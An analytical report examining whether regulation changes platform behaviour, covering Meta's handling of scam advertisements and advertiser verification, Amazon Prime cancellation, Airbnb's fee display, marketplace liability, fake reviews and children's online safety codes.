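According to Reuters, Meta's staff believed that universal verification would reduce scams and that they could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of total revenue lost from advertisers who would not or could not verify. Managers also worried that if everyone had to verify, fewer businesses might pay for a programme that charges up to $349.99 a month for a verified badge and better customer support.

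Meta chose what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, lobbying against advertiser verification rules and accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that the company acts only when forced, and said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. Meta had consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google, and staff wrote that its price of at least $20 per advertiser was too high. Stone said Meta turned the company down because its process took too long.

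### Expected fines and expected revenue

| Estimate in Meta's documents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from higher-risk scam advertisements | About $7 billion a year |
| Fines for scam advertisements | Up to $1 billion |
| Introducing universal verification | About $2 billion |
| Revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers | Up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 revenue |
| Possible European and British rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses | Up to $9.3 billion |

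Meta regarded fines as certain, but even if it paid the full $1 billion every year, it would keep $6 billion of its annual revenue from higher-risk scam advertisements. Its profit from these advertisements was smaller than the revenue, but the fines would exceed that profit only if it were less than a seventh of the revenue. In a November 2024 document, staff noted that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

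Avoiding fines of this size would not offset the cost of universal verification either, which could reach $9.9 billion in the first year. Liability for victims' losses could change the calculation. Meta estimated that it would owe up to $9.3 billion under such rules in Europe and Britain alone, close to the first-year cost of verifying advertisers worldwide. Both figures are upper limits, but they suggest that a law making Meta repay victims would be a far stronger incentive than the fines it expected.

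Before any worldwide law existed, Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 percent in 2027. But in October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. This is unusually direct evidence for the moderate version of the claim, because it shows managers using the threat of regulation to decide which users to protect first.

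### Taiwan raises the price

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Its regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did too little in the following months to satisfy the regulators. In 2024, new rules required large platforms to verify every advertiser, and regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement.

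Meta's staff calculated that if the company disobeyed, the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so even leaving the country would be cheaper. Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadlines. The documents don't include its Taiwanese profit, but they do include its estimate that 18 percent of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. That implies total advertising revenue in Taiwan of about $1.9 billion a year. About 10,600 fines would have consumed all of that revenue, and fewer would have wiped out the profit.

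Meta complied even though Taiwan is a market of only 23 million people. The fine applied to each advertisement, so Meta would owe more if it ran more scam advertisements. Taiwan's government also built its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, which made violations more likely to be found. In 2025 the government fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations. A large penalty can change a company's behaviour without raising much money, because a company that complies rarely has to pay it.

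In a small Reuters test in November 2025, Horwitz told agencies that resell Meta's advertising that he wanted to break Meta's rules, then paid them to run advertisements suggesting that people could earn 10 percent a week. More than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil saw the advertisements, but Meta's system blocked them in Taiwan and Singapore, which both require advertiser verification.

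### Why two measures of success disagree

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96 percent and advertisements that impersonated someone by 94 percent over the past year.

Both could be right, because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam advertisements in general, while the ministry measured a year's change in two kinds of scam. During that year, Taiwan was also scanning advertisements, running a website where citizens could report fraud, and working with private companies to detect it.

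As an invented example, suppose Taiwanese users saw 1,000 different scam advertisements before the rules, of which 200 promoted investments or impersonated someone. If those 200 fell by 95 percent, 10 would remain. If the other 800, such as those for fake health supplements, fell to 700, the total would be 710, a drop of 29 percent. Some scammers might also switch from investments to a kind of fraud that the ministry watched less closely.

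Meta's figure better shows the effect of verification by itself. That effect is modest, which supports Stone's point that verification works best with other tools. The ministry's figures better reflect Taiwan's whole programme, but the ministry has an interest in showing that its programme works.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

A scammer who pays Meta to reach several countries may spend just as much after one of them requires verification. If an unverified advertiser pays $1,000 to reach people in Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and Meta blocks the advertisement in Taiwan, its system can spend the same $1,000 showing it to more Canadians and Australians. This displacement reduces scams in Taiwan and preserves Meta's revenue, but exposes people elsewhere to more scams.

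Meta's tests confirmed that revenue from advertisements blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", as staff wrote in March 2025. They added, "This would go for harm as well". The drop of up to 29 percent therefore overstates how much verification in a few countries reduced scams worldwide. Obeying Taiwan's law also cost Meta less than it appeared to, because Meta recovered much of the lost revenue elsewhere.

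In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, staff warned that countries receiving the diverted scams would probably crack down as well. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes. In November 2024, staff proposed announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers "in order to better negotiate with lawmakers". This pre-emptive self-regulation would have let Meta choose the timetable and define verification itself. Meta planned to announce the goal in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents contain no explanation.

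### Japan and Hong Kong

In 2024, Japanese regulators complained about fake investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify all advertisers. Meta knew that officials were checking its progress by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads. Staff found the terms and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most often, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

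These deletions removed real scams from Meta's platforms as well as the library. But Meta concentrated them where officials would look, so the search results improved more than the platforms did. Staff wrote that they wanted to make scam advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and later reported finding none in the last four days of the effort. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party legislator, said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Japan did not require universal verification.

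Stone said the work was not misleading, because fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. That defence is weak because staff had copied the searches they expected regulators to make, rather than searching for scams in general. The work comes close to symbolic compliance, although Meta had no legal duty to comply with. The sequence of events does not prove that cleaner search results persuaded Japan to hold back, and Japan's communications ministry declined to comment.

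Reuters reports that Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for delaying verification rules. Under the playbook, Meta would promise regulators a voluntary process a year before an expected rule and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it would verify only "new and risky" advertisers, and if a rule came anyway, it would ask for an extension. Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. In Maxwell and colleagues' model of pre-emption, companies have to offer enough real protection to satisfy the public. Under the playbook, a promise and a partial measure might satisfy regulators for a year or more.

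In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" in 2025. Google also signed it, saying it did so voluntarily because the charter would benefit customers. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had led the regulators to relax rules that would have forced Meta to verify financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The regulators said they had no power to require advertiser verification, so Meta may have faced less risk than its lobbyist implied. Meta introduced universal verification in Taiwan, where regulators could impose ruinous fines, but not in Japan or Hong Kong, where it faced pressure but no legal requirement.

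### What moved Google?

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 said it had verified more than 90 percent of them. Taiwan passed its first verification law three years after Google's announcement, so that law did not force the decision, though Google may have expected such rules. Google may also have wanted to reassure legitimate advertisers or save the cost of repeatedly banning the same fraudsters. The Reuters reports contain no internal Google memos about the decision, so they don't show why Google made it.

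Google's decision counts as evidence against the moderate version of the claim, unless someone can identify a specific threat that came before the announcement and was serious enough to influence it. The decision also shows that at least one very large advertising company could afford verification.

Google's verification checks may have made it harder to advertise scams there. Meta staff studied online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded in April 2025 that "It is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". They did not explain why, so verification may be only part of the reason. Some scammers may also have moved from Google to Meta. Check My Ads, a nonprofit that campaigns for compulsory verification, argues in *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) that scammers move between platforms because there is no standard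 check.

Google's decision also increased the pressure on Meta. Meta staff wrote in November 2024 that the decision was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". Once one company has verified most of its advertisers, its rivals find it harder to persuade a regulator that verification is impractical.

### A new goal for verification

In March 2026, Meta said verified advertisers would bring in 90 percent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. The verified share had already risen from 55 percent in 2024.

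Google's 90 percent is a share of advertisers, whereas Meta's is a share of revenue, which is easier to reach because a few large companies spend so much. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so the remaining 10 percent would be worth about $20 billion a year. Verified advertisers can also be dishonest. Before Taiwan's rules, they produced half as much problematic advertising there as unverified advertisers did.

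In November 2026, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan said that half of its advertisers had passed verification, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). It is unclear whether she meant advertisers in Turkey or worldwide. The figure does not show how close Meta is to its goal, because half of advertisers could account for either more or less than 90 percent of revenue.

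Meta announced the goal while facing both bad publicity and legal pressure. The Reuters reports had appeared a few months earlier, two American senators had asked regulators to investigate, and the European Commission had demanded information about scam advertisements. The US Virgin Islands had also sued Meta. The Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* describes the suit as the first attempt by an attorney general to address scams on Meta's platforms. A legal motive is plausible because Meta had earlier planned to use a verification goal in negotiations with lawmakers, but the timing doesn't show whether Meta was responding to legal pressure or to bad publicity.

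### American courts and the European Commission

More lawsuits followed, including one that Santa Clara County, California, filed in May 2026. The county accused Meta of knowingly profiting from billions of scam advertisements and asked for civil penalties and repayment of victims' losses (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it would fight the case.

Private plaintiffs have had little success so far. In June, a federal judge dismissed a case about investment scams because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Another threw out a suit over fraudulent property advertisements (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). Meta has also invoked Section 230, the American legal shield for platforms, against a suit over advertisements that used real financial advisers' faces (Stanciuc,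 *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America, which has brought its own case, argues that the shield does not cover such claims (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). As long as judges keep dismissing such cases, American liability adds little to the penalties Meta can expect.

European law poses a bigger threat. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026, after an investigation that began in April 2024, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken this law. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), states that people in the European Union saw deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram billions of times. It accuses Meta of failing to study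 scammers' tactics properly, detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, or give users adequate tools for reporting them. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission names advertiser verification as one possible remedy.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it already used advertiser verification and had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in a year. These totals show effort, but they could rise either because Meta catches a larger share of scams or because scammers submit more. Meta has also reported that users' reports of scam advertisements fell by more than half. This is better evidence of improvement, but it depends on how many victims report scams, and Meta's staff estimated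 in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about scam messages.

Meta can now examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That is at least twelve times the fines Meta's staff had expected and about 20 months of revenue from the higher-risk scam advertisements.

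## Do the same companies treat customers better where the law is stricter?

Meta verifies every advertiser in Taiwan, where the law requires it, but not in most other countries. Amazon and Airbnb have also treated customers differently from one country to another. These comparisons are most informative when the dates are known, because the dates show whether customers got a protection soon after their own authorities demanded it and how long customers elsewhere waited.

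### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and streaming video, cost Americans $139 a year in 2023. They could join with one or two clicks, but according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), leaving had long taken at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon named this process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Pressing "End Membership" only started the process. Customers then had to get past reminders of their benefits and offers of cheaper plans, and click "Continue to Cancel" twice. The last page had five options, and only the bottom one ended the membership immediately.

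European consumer groups complained about similar obstacles, and in April 2021 the European Commission and national authorities opened a joint action. Amazon first labelled the cancel button more clearly and shortened the text around it. From 1 July 2022, it let customers in the European Union and the rest of the European Economic Area cancel with two clicks on any device, according to the European Commission's *Amazon Prime changes its cancellation practices to comply with EU consumer rules* (2022).

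The FTC alleges that Amazon did not substantially change its cancellation process in the United States until about April 2023, nine months after Europeans got the two-click version. Even then, cancelling took Americans five or six clicks, according to Courthouse News's report of the FTC's allegations. Technical difficulty can't explain the delay, because Amazon was already running a simpler process in Europe.

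Money is a more likely explanation. Prime's subscription fees brought in $25 billion a year, and Amazon judged the department in charge by the number of Prime subscribers. The complaint quotes an internal memo that rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC alleges that executives slowed or rejected simpler ways to cancel for the same reason. Amazon denied wrongdoing, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company made joining and leaving Prime "clear and simple" by design.

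The timing strongly suggests that the European authorities caused the European change, since Amazon made it during talks with them and only in the countries they represented. But American customers are an imperfect comparison group, because Amazon was under some legal pressure in the US too. The FTC sent it a formal demand for information on 30 June 2022, the day before the European change took effect. Amazon made the American change nine months later, shortly before the FTC sued in June 2023. The gap therefore shows the difference between authorities who had told Amazon what to change and an investigation that had not yet led to a lawsuit.

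The case went to trial on 22 September 2025, and Amazon settled on the fourth day (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected. Amazon must now give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must also disclose the price and renewal terms clearly, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join.

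The settlement may have changed little about how Prime works. Amazon said it only had to keep its current sign-up and cancellation processes, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*. If so, most of the improvement came while the company was under investigation or fighting the lawsuit, and the settlement's main effect on future customers is to make the old methods expensive to bring back. Amazon had refunded more than $845 million to past customers by September 2026, and a revised order has raised the maximum payment from $51 to $200 per person, according to the FTC.

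The $2.5 billion equals about five weeks of Prime subscription fees at the 2023 rate. That is far more than the five hours of revenue Google paid in the Safari case, but a company that kept subscribers for years through a confusing process could still earn more from it than it pays. The order also binds only Amazon. In July 2025 an appeals court blocked an FTC rule that would have required every company to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, the ABA Journal reported, so other companies' customers must rely on the older, more general laws that the FTC used against Amazon.

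### Airbnb's full prices

Airbnb hosts set a nightly price and can add a cleaning fee, and Airbnb adds a service fee. For years, its search results in most countries showed only the nightly price. A guest could click on a flat advertised at £100 a night and find that it cost £150 a night with fees.

Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, was the first to object to Airbnb leaving mandatory fees out of its headline prices. In October 2015, Airbnb signed a court-enforceable undertaking that, by the end of that year, it would include those fees in the headline prices it showed Australians whenever it could calculate them. It did not do the same for Europeans until their authorities acted too. In July 2018, the European Commission and national regulators told Airbnb to show total prices from the first search. They gave it until the end of August to propose changes and warned of enforcement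 action if its answer was unsatisfactory, according to the Norwegian Consumer Authority's *The European Commission and EU consumer authorities push Airbnb to comply*. Airbnb agreed in September and made the change by January 2019.

| Customers | Legal event | Full prices by default |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Undertaking, October 2015 | Promised by end of 2015 |
| European Union | Regulators' demand, July 2018 | January 2019 |
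| United States | Federal fees rule, in force 12 May 2025 | April 2025 |
| Most other countries | None that applied everywhere | April 2025 |

Airbnb chose which price to show based on the customer's location rather than the property's. Tran, Madio and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, reproduce a search for places to stay in London in February 2020. From an internet address in the European Union, the results showed the total price per night, while from an American address they left out the extra fees. The company, website and city were the same, so this is about as close as a comparison can come to changing only the law.

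Airbnb defended its American practice. In January 2020 a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that the company was "fully committed to price transparency" and that guests saw a total once they entered their dates. A bill in the House of Representatives to require full prices for short-term lodging nationwide was still waiting for a committee vote. The threat of a law changed little in this case. Airbnb had changed its European website within months of a demand with a deadline, but a bill that might never pass gave it much less reason to act.

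Airbnb took a partial step toward showing total prices before American law required it. In 2022 its chief executive promised more transparent prices, and the company then added a switch that let guests in the United States and more than 200 other countries and regions see totals in search results. Almost 17 million guests had used it by the end of 2024, according to Airbnb's *Total price display is now standard for guests worldwide*. The switch is some evidence of voluntary protection, though the FTC began considering a rule on hidden fees in autumn 2022. An optional switch also costs the company less than a new default, because guests who never use it still see the lower price first.

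In April 2025 Airbnb made total prices the default everywhere, so American guests got them more than six years after Europeans did. Its announcement cited guests' wish for affordability and transparency and did not mention the American rule due to take effect within weeks. heise online's *Airbnb now also shows total prices with extra fees directly worldwide* called the timing "probably no coincidence". The rule would also stop American rivals from looking cheaper by leaving out their fees, as StubHub's rivals had done.

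### Did guests pay less?

Seeing the full price makes places easier to compare but does not guarantee a lower bill. Tran and colleagues followed London listings through 2018 and 2019, before and after the European change. They estimated how many guests came from the European Union using the home locations of people who had reviewed nearby listings, because they could not see where guests searched from. Cleaning fees were rising across the city, but they rose by 60 to 70 pence less at listings in areas with more European guests, a difference of about 2 percent of the average fee of about £34. A comparison with New York, where Airbnb's local website still left the fees out, gave a larger difference of about 4 percent.

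Some hosts raised their prices. Suppose one host charges £100 a night plus a £60 cleaning fee, and a neighbour charges £110 with no fee. For a two-night stay, the first flat costs £130 a night, but a neighbour who sees only the £100 will think his own flat is more expensive. Once the website shows totals, he sees that his flat is £20 cheaper and that he can charge more. The researchers found that listings whose prices looked most improved by the new display raised them by about £8 a night, or 6 percent, compared with other listings. Similar hosts in New York did not.

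*Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the change helped some guests and hurt others. Someone who used to book the flat with no cleaning fee may now pay more for it. This is a reason not to treat the display rule as a simple gain for consumers, even though it did what regulators asked and ended a misleading first price.

### Dangerous goods from outside sellers

The law on marketplace liability varies within the United States. In August 2020, a court ruled against Amazon in *Bolger*, a case about a laptop battery that Angela Bolger had bought from E-Life, a fictitious name used by a Hong Kong company. It was the only published American ruling of its kind at the time, according to the ABA Journal's *Amazon may be liable for injuries caused by defective products*. The California Supreme Court declined to hear Amazon's appeal, and the hoverboard ruling followed in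 2021 (Proskauer's *Another Court Gets on Hover Board with Online Marketplace Liability*). Most other American jurisdictions that had considered the question still held only sellers and manufacturers responsible (Wilson Sonsini's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects?*, 2021).

In August 2021 Amazon told customers throughout the country that if a defective product injured someone or damaged their property, Amazon itself would pay valid claims under $1,000, whoever had sold the product. It said it might also step in on larger claims, and it presented the offer as an extension of its existing refund guarantee.

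The timing of the offer supports only a weak causal conclusion. Amazon made it a year after *Bolger* and a few months after the hoverboard ruling, but may also have wanted to reassure shoppers or settle small claims before they reached a lawyer. Unlike the Prime and Airbnb changes, the offer was not limited to the place where the law had tightened, so customers elsewhere can't serve as a comparison group. Amazon also faced a newer legal threat, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that orders recalls, had sued it a few weeks before the offer.

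The offer was also much narrower than the liability in *Bolger*, and a Californian with severe burns gained far more from the right to sue. Amazon said that claims under $1,000 made up more than 80 percent of cases, but the remaining cases could account for most of the harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, with 80 of $300 and 20 of $20,000, the smaller claims would make up less than 6 percent of the losses. Payment of even those smaller claims sounded guaranteed but was not, because Amazon reserved the right to reject any request in its *A-to-z Claims Process Terms and Conditions* (2021). The current terms, *A-to-z Guarantee for Property Damage and Personal Injury*, also require the incident to have happened within the last 90 days.

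The safety agency's own case took three and a half years to reach a final order. It concerned more than 400,000 products, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and hair dryers without protection against electric shock. Amazon had already stopped selling them, warned buyers and given them Amazon credit. The agency considered this inadequate, partly because a buyer who gets a credit may keep using the hair dryer. In July 2024 it decided that Amazon was legally a distributor of goods that it stores and ships for outside sellers, and so was responsible for recalling them. It issued the final order in January 2025. Amazon challenged the order in court two months later, arguing that it only provides logistics for these sellers. The case had by then produced a ruling on who was responsible, but most of the practical protection came from what Amazon had done at the beginning.

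### Fake reviews in Britain

Google gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority undertakings on fake reviews in January 2025, about four years after the regulator opened its investigation and five months before Amazon gave its own. Google agreed to act against businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, including by placing warnings on their profiles, and to report to the regulator for three years.

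*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) had already shown how the trade worked by tracking about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor and that buyers had been misled. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the reviews had helped to sell the products.

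The study also found that Amazon briefly deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual in 2020. Amazon could evidently remove more reviews than it normally did, and it did so before any British undertaking required it to.

The undertakings came from an investigation of fake reviews, so the regulator very probably caused them. British shoppers do not necessarily see fewer fake reviews than Americans now, because the undertakings cover the companies' procedures and set no maximum number of fake reviews. Researchers could test whether they do by repeating the study on Amazon's British and American websites. They would have to account for fraudsters moving from one site to the other, and for Amazon using the same detection software on both.

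### When one region's rule reaches others

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies following European Union rules worldwide. She argues that the effect depends partly on whether a company can cheaply treat markets separately. A manufacturer may find it easier to build one safer charger than two versions. A website can check where a visitor is and show a different screen, so a company can withhold a protection that reduces revenue at little cost. At first, Amazon offered two-click cancellation and Airbnb displayed full prices only in the regions where regulators had demanded them.

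Airbnb's worldwide switch to showing full prices by default in 2025 shows that such a protection can still spread. Full prices were already the default in Europe, Australia, Canada and South Korea, and an American rule was about to require them in one of its most important markets. Keeping a separate display for the remaining countries would probably have brought in too little extra revenue to be worth the trouble. Amazon's injury offer promises so little that it is cheap to extend, and it has also spread to Britain, where it covers most valid claims under £1,000 (Which?'s *Amazon’s A-Z guarantee now includes damage caused by unsafe products*).

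Airbnb kept showing full prices in Britain after European Union rules stopped applying there at the end of 2020, as Tran and colleagues note. This does not show how Airbnb would behave without a legal duty, because British law contained the same ban on misleading prices.

By the summer of 2025, Airbnb showed its fees at the start both in the United States, where a rule required it, and in countries with no such rule, so comparing countries then would have missed any effect of the American rule. The remaining differences follow the law fairly closely. In the European Union, the first price Airbnb shows includes taxes as well as fees. Its worldwide standard is the total before taxes, which is all the American rule requires.

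## Have children's safety laws changed products, and are children safer?

Researchers could see the law's effect on Airbnb by searching for the same rooms from two countries. Protections for children are harder to trace to a law because social media companies change many settings each year, often worldwide, and rarely say why.

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code covers online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's privacy regulator, issued it under data protection law, and it took full effect in September 2021. Services must give children high-privacy settings by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. Two broader laws followed. The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising to children based on profiles of their behaviour, and Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children from harmful content.

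### Counting announcements

Steve Wood, a privacy consultant, looked for the effects of these laws in companies' own blog posts, press releases and policy updates. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced to improve children's privacy or safety. Of these, 63 were defaults, which protect children automatically. Another 37 were tools that a child or parent has to switch on, such as parental controls. The rest gave families information or support, such as a new way to report abuse.

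| Year | Changes announced | Legal event |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | |
| 2018 | 7 | |
| 2019 | 12 | |
| 2020 | 10 | Code passed, with a year to comply |
| 2021 | 42 | Code takes full effect |
| 2022 | 16 | EU passes Digital Services Act |
| 2023 | 30 | Britain passes Online Safety Act |
| Early 2024 | 8 | Digital Services Act takes full effect |

The companies announced more changes in 2021 than in the previous four years combined. Of the 42 changes that year, 25 were default settings, compared with 12 in all the earlier years. Instagram started giving new users under 16 private accounts, and Google turned off location history for under-18s with no way to turn it back on. The Code asks for settings like these.

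Only five of the announcements mentioned a law, and none mentioned the Code. Wood therefore linked changes to laws by their timing and content, which he acknowledges can't establish what caused each change. The link is much firmer for the few changes that also applied in the same place as the law. In 2023, for example, TikTok stopped using the activity of 13-to-17-year-olds in the European Union to target advertisements at them, as the Digital Services Act required. Wood could not tell which countries most of the 128 changes applied to.

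The yearly totals are rough. Seven of the 42 changes in 2021 came from a single TikTok blog post, which Wood split into separate entries. Another change, an Instagram option for reporting posts about eating disorders, has little to do with children's data. The list contains nothing from TikTok before 2019 or from Snap before 2021, so part of the rise may reflect how much the companies published. Wood also asked 50 companies what they had changed and why. Eight replied, and none gave a detailed breakdown by law.

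Wood and his funder both have ties to the Code. The research centre that published the study is funded by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group whose chair, Baroness Kidron, was the Code's main architect. Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO. Children and Screens, an American institute, reached a similar result, counting 91 changes, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Children and Screens on UK’s Age Appropriate Design Code Impact*. But the institute's *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024) also relied on press releases, so its count has many of the same weaknesses.

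### What the companies said about the law

In their announcements, the four companies presented the changes as proactive investments in children's safety. TikTok's Michael Beckerman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2021 that the company had "voluntarily implemented" much of the Code in the United States. This was voluntary in the sense that the British Code does not bind services in the United States. But TikTok was copying rules it already had to follow in Britain, which suggests that the Code had influence beyond Britain.

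The companies gave the Code more credit when they spoke to the British Parliament. A year before the deadline, TikTok's Theo Bertram told a committee that the Code was "already changing our business operations". Google wrote in 2021 that it had added protections for children and teenagers to comply with the Code. Companies have some reason to flatter legislators, but they also have a reason not to say publicly that a law worked, since doing so may encourage more laws. The statements to Parliament fit the dates better than the claim that the companies acted entirely voluntarily.

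All four companies belong to NetChoice, a trade association that sued to block a California law modelled on the Code and won an injunction in 2023. The case shows that the companies' support for the British Code did not extend to a similar law at home. It doesn't show that they opposed private accounts for teenagers, because NetChoice argued that the law violated free speech.

The evidence favours the moderate version of the claim about legal pressure. The Code was a specific threat, it came before most of the changes, and the companies told Parliament that it mattered. The strong version has weaker support, because Instagram introduced a filter for bullying comments in 2018 and Wood identifies no law that required it.

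By early 2024, the ICO had taken no formal enforcement action under the Code, yet companies had changed their products. Belgium's unenforced ban on loot boxes had much less effect. The difference may be partly because the ICO contacted 55 companies about the Code and carried out 11 audits, so companies knew it was watching. Making teenagers' accounts private also probably costs a platform less than removing loot boxes costs a game company.

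### From defaults to parental controls

Wood's second study covers 70 services, including games and AI chatbots, from 2024 to 2026 and records 108 changes, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). Only five companies answered his questions. The total can't be compared directly with the earlier 128 changes, which came from four companies over about seven years.

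At those four companies, tools had replaced defaults as the largest category of new changes, and parental controls were the most common tool. This shift matters because a parental control, unlike a default, works only if a parent finds it, understands it and turns it on (Posos Devrani, 2026, *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*).

Few parents use parental controls. Snap told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18 had them, or fewer than one in a hundred. The Washington Post reported, based on unnamed sources, that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on, and that fewer than 10 percent of those parents had changed any settings. If that is right, parents had changed the settings of fewer than one teenager in a hundred. A research review that Wood cites found mixed results even among families that use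 parental controls, though parents valued them as part of a broader approach.

One innocent explanation for the shift is that the big four had already introduced many defaults by 2024. The study counts only new changes, so it doesn't show that they removed earlier defaults. Smaller services, which had more catching up to do, were still mostly adding defaults. But 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* argues that the big companies did not change the default practices that earn them the most. A Harvard study estimated that six platforms made nearly $11 billion from advertising to American minors in 2022. A control that almost nobody uses puts little of that money at risk, so the incentive formula predicts that platforms will prefer it to a default that reduces the time children spend on the service.

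The Online Safety Act may contribute to the problem because it treats a company that follows the codes written by Ofcom, the regulator, as having met its safety duties. The company then has no further legal reason to reduce a danger that the codes address poorly. Wood wants Parliament to remove this protection. Without some check on results, a company can practise symbolic compliance by adding tools that satisfy a regulator but barely reduce the harm.

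Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok also faced a series of American lawsuits in these years, which makes it harder to say which law the companies were responding to. The lawsuits accuse them of building addictive products that harm young people, which the companies deny. The first went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, according to The New York Times' *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026).

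### Did children see less harm?

The number of product changes is a poor measure of children's safety, which has to be judged by what happens to children. A platform could announce ten new settings while children keep seeing the same videos, or prevent a great deal of harm with one change that adds a single entry to Wood's list.

Ofcom surveyed children aged 8 to 17 in March and April 2025 and again in November and December, before and after the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children began on 25 July. In the second survey, children reported seeing less of some harmful content, such as encouragement to take harmful substances. But according to Our Safer Schools, their exposure to content about suicide, self-harm and bullying stayed level or rose, even though the Act prioritises protecting children from it. Among 11-to-17-year-olds, 35 percent said they had come across harmful content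 while scrolling through their feeds, and only 1 percent while searching for it.

The results also differed by platform. Lisbon Council's *Service associated with recalled exposure to harmful content* shows that the share of children who linked harmful content to TikTok rose nine points to 53 percent, while the share who linked it to Facebook fell from 38 to 31 percent.

These surveys can't show whether the Act worked. The second came only four months after the duties began, and Ofcom had no comparison group of similar children not covered by the law. Publicity about the Act may also have made children quicker to recognise and report harmful content. Still, a large and immediate improvement would probably have shown up in the results.

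Researchers can open test accounts instead of relying on children's memories. In one test described by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl. The platform recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes, before they had chosen any preferences. A 2026 repeat of the research is finding some improvement. Researchers can't tell from one test account how often real children see such content, but they can repeat the test after each change in the law.

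### Getting round the age checks

Many protections depend on a platform knowing which users are children. A 12-year-old who registers as an adult gets an adult's default settings. Of the 70 services in Wood's second study, 46 estimated or checked users' ages. Eleven relied only on users stating their age, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

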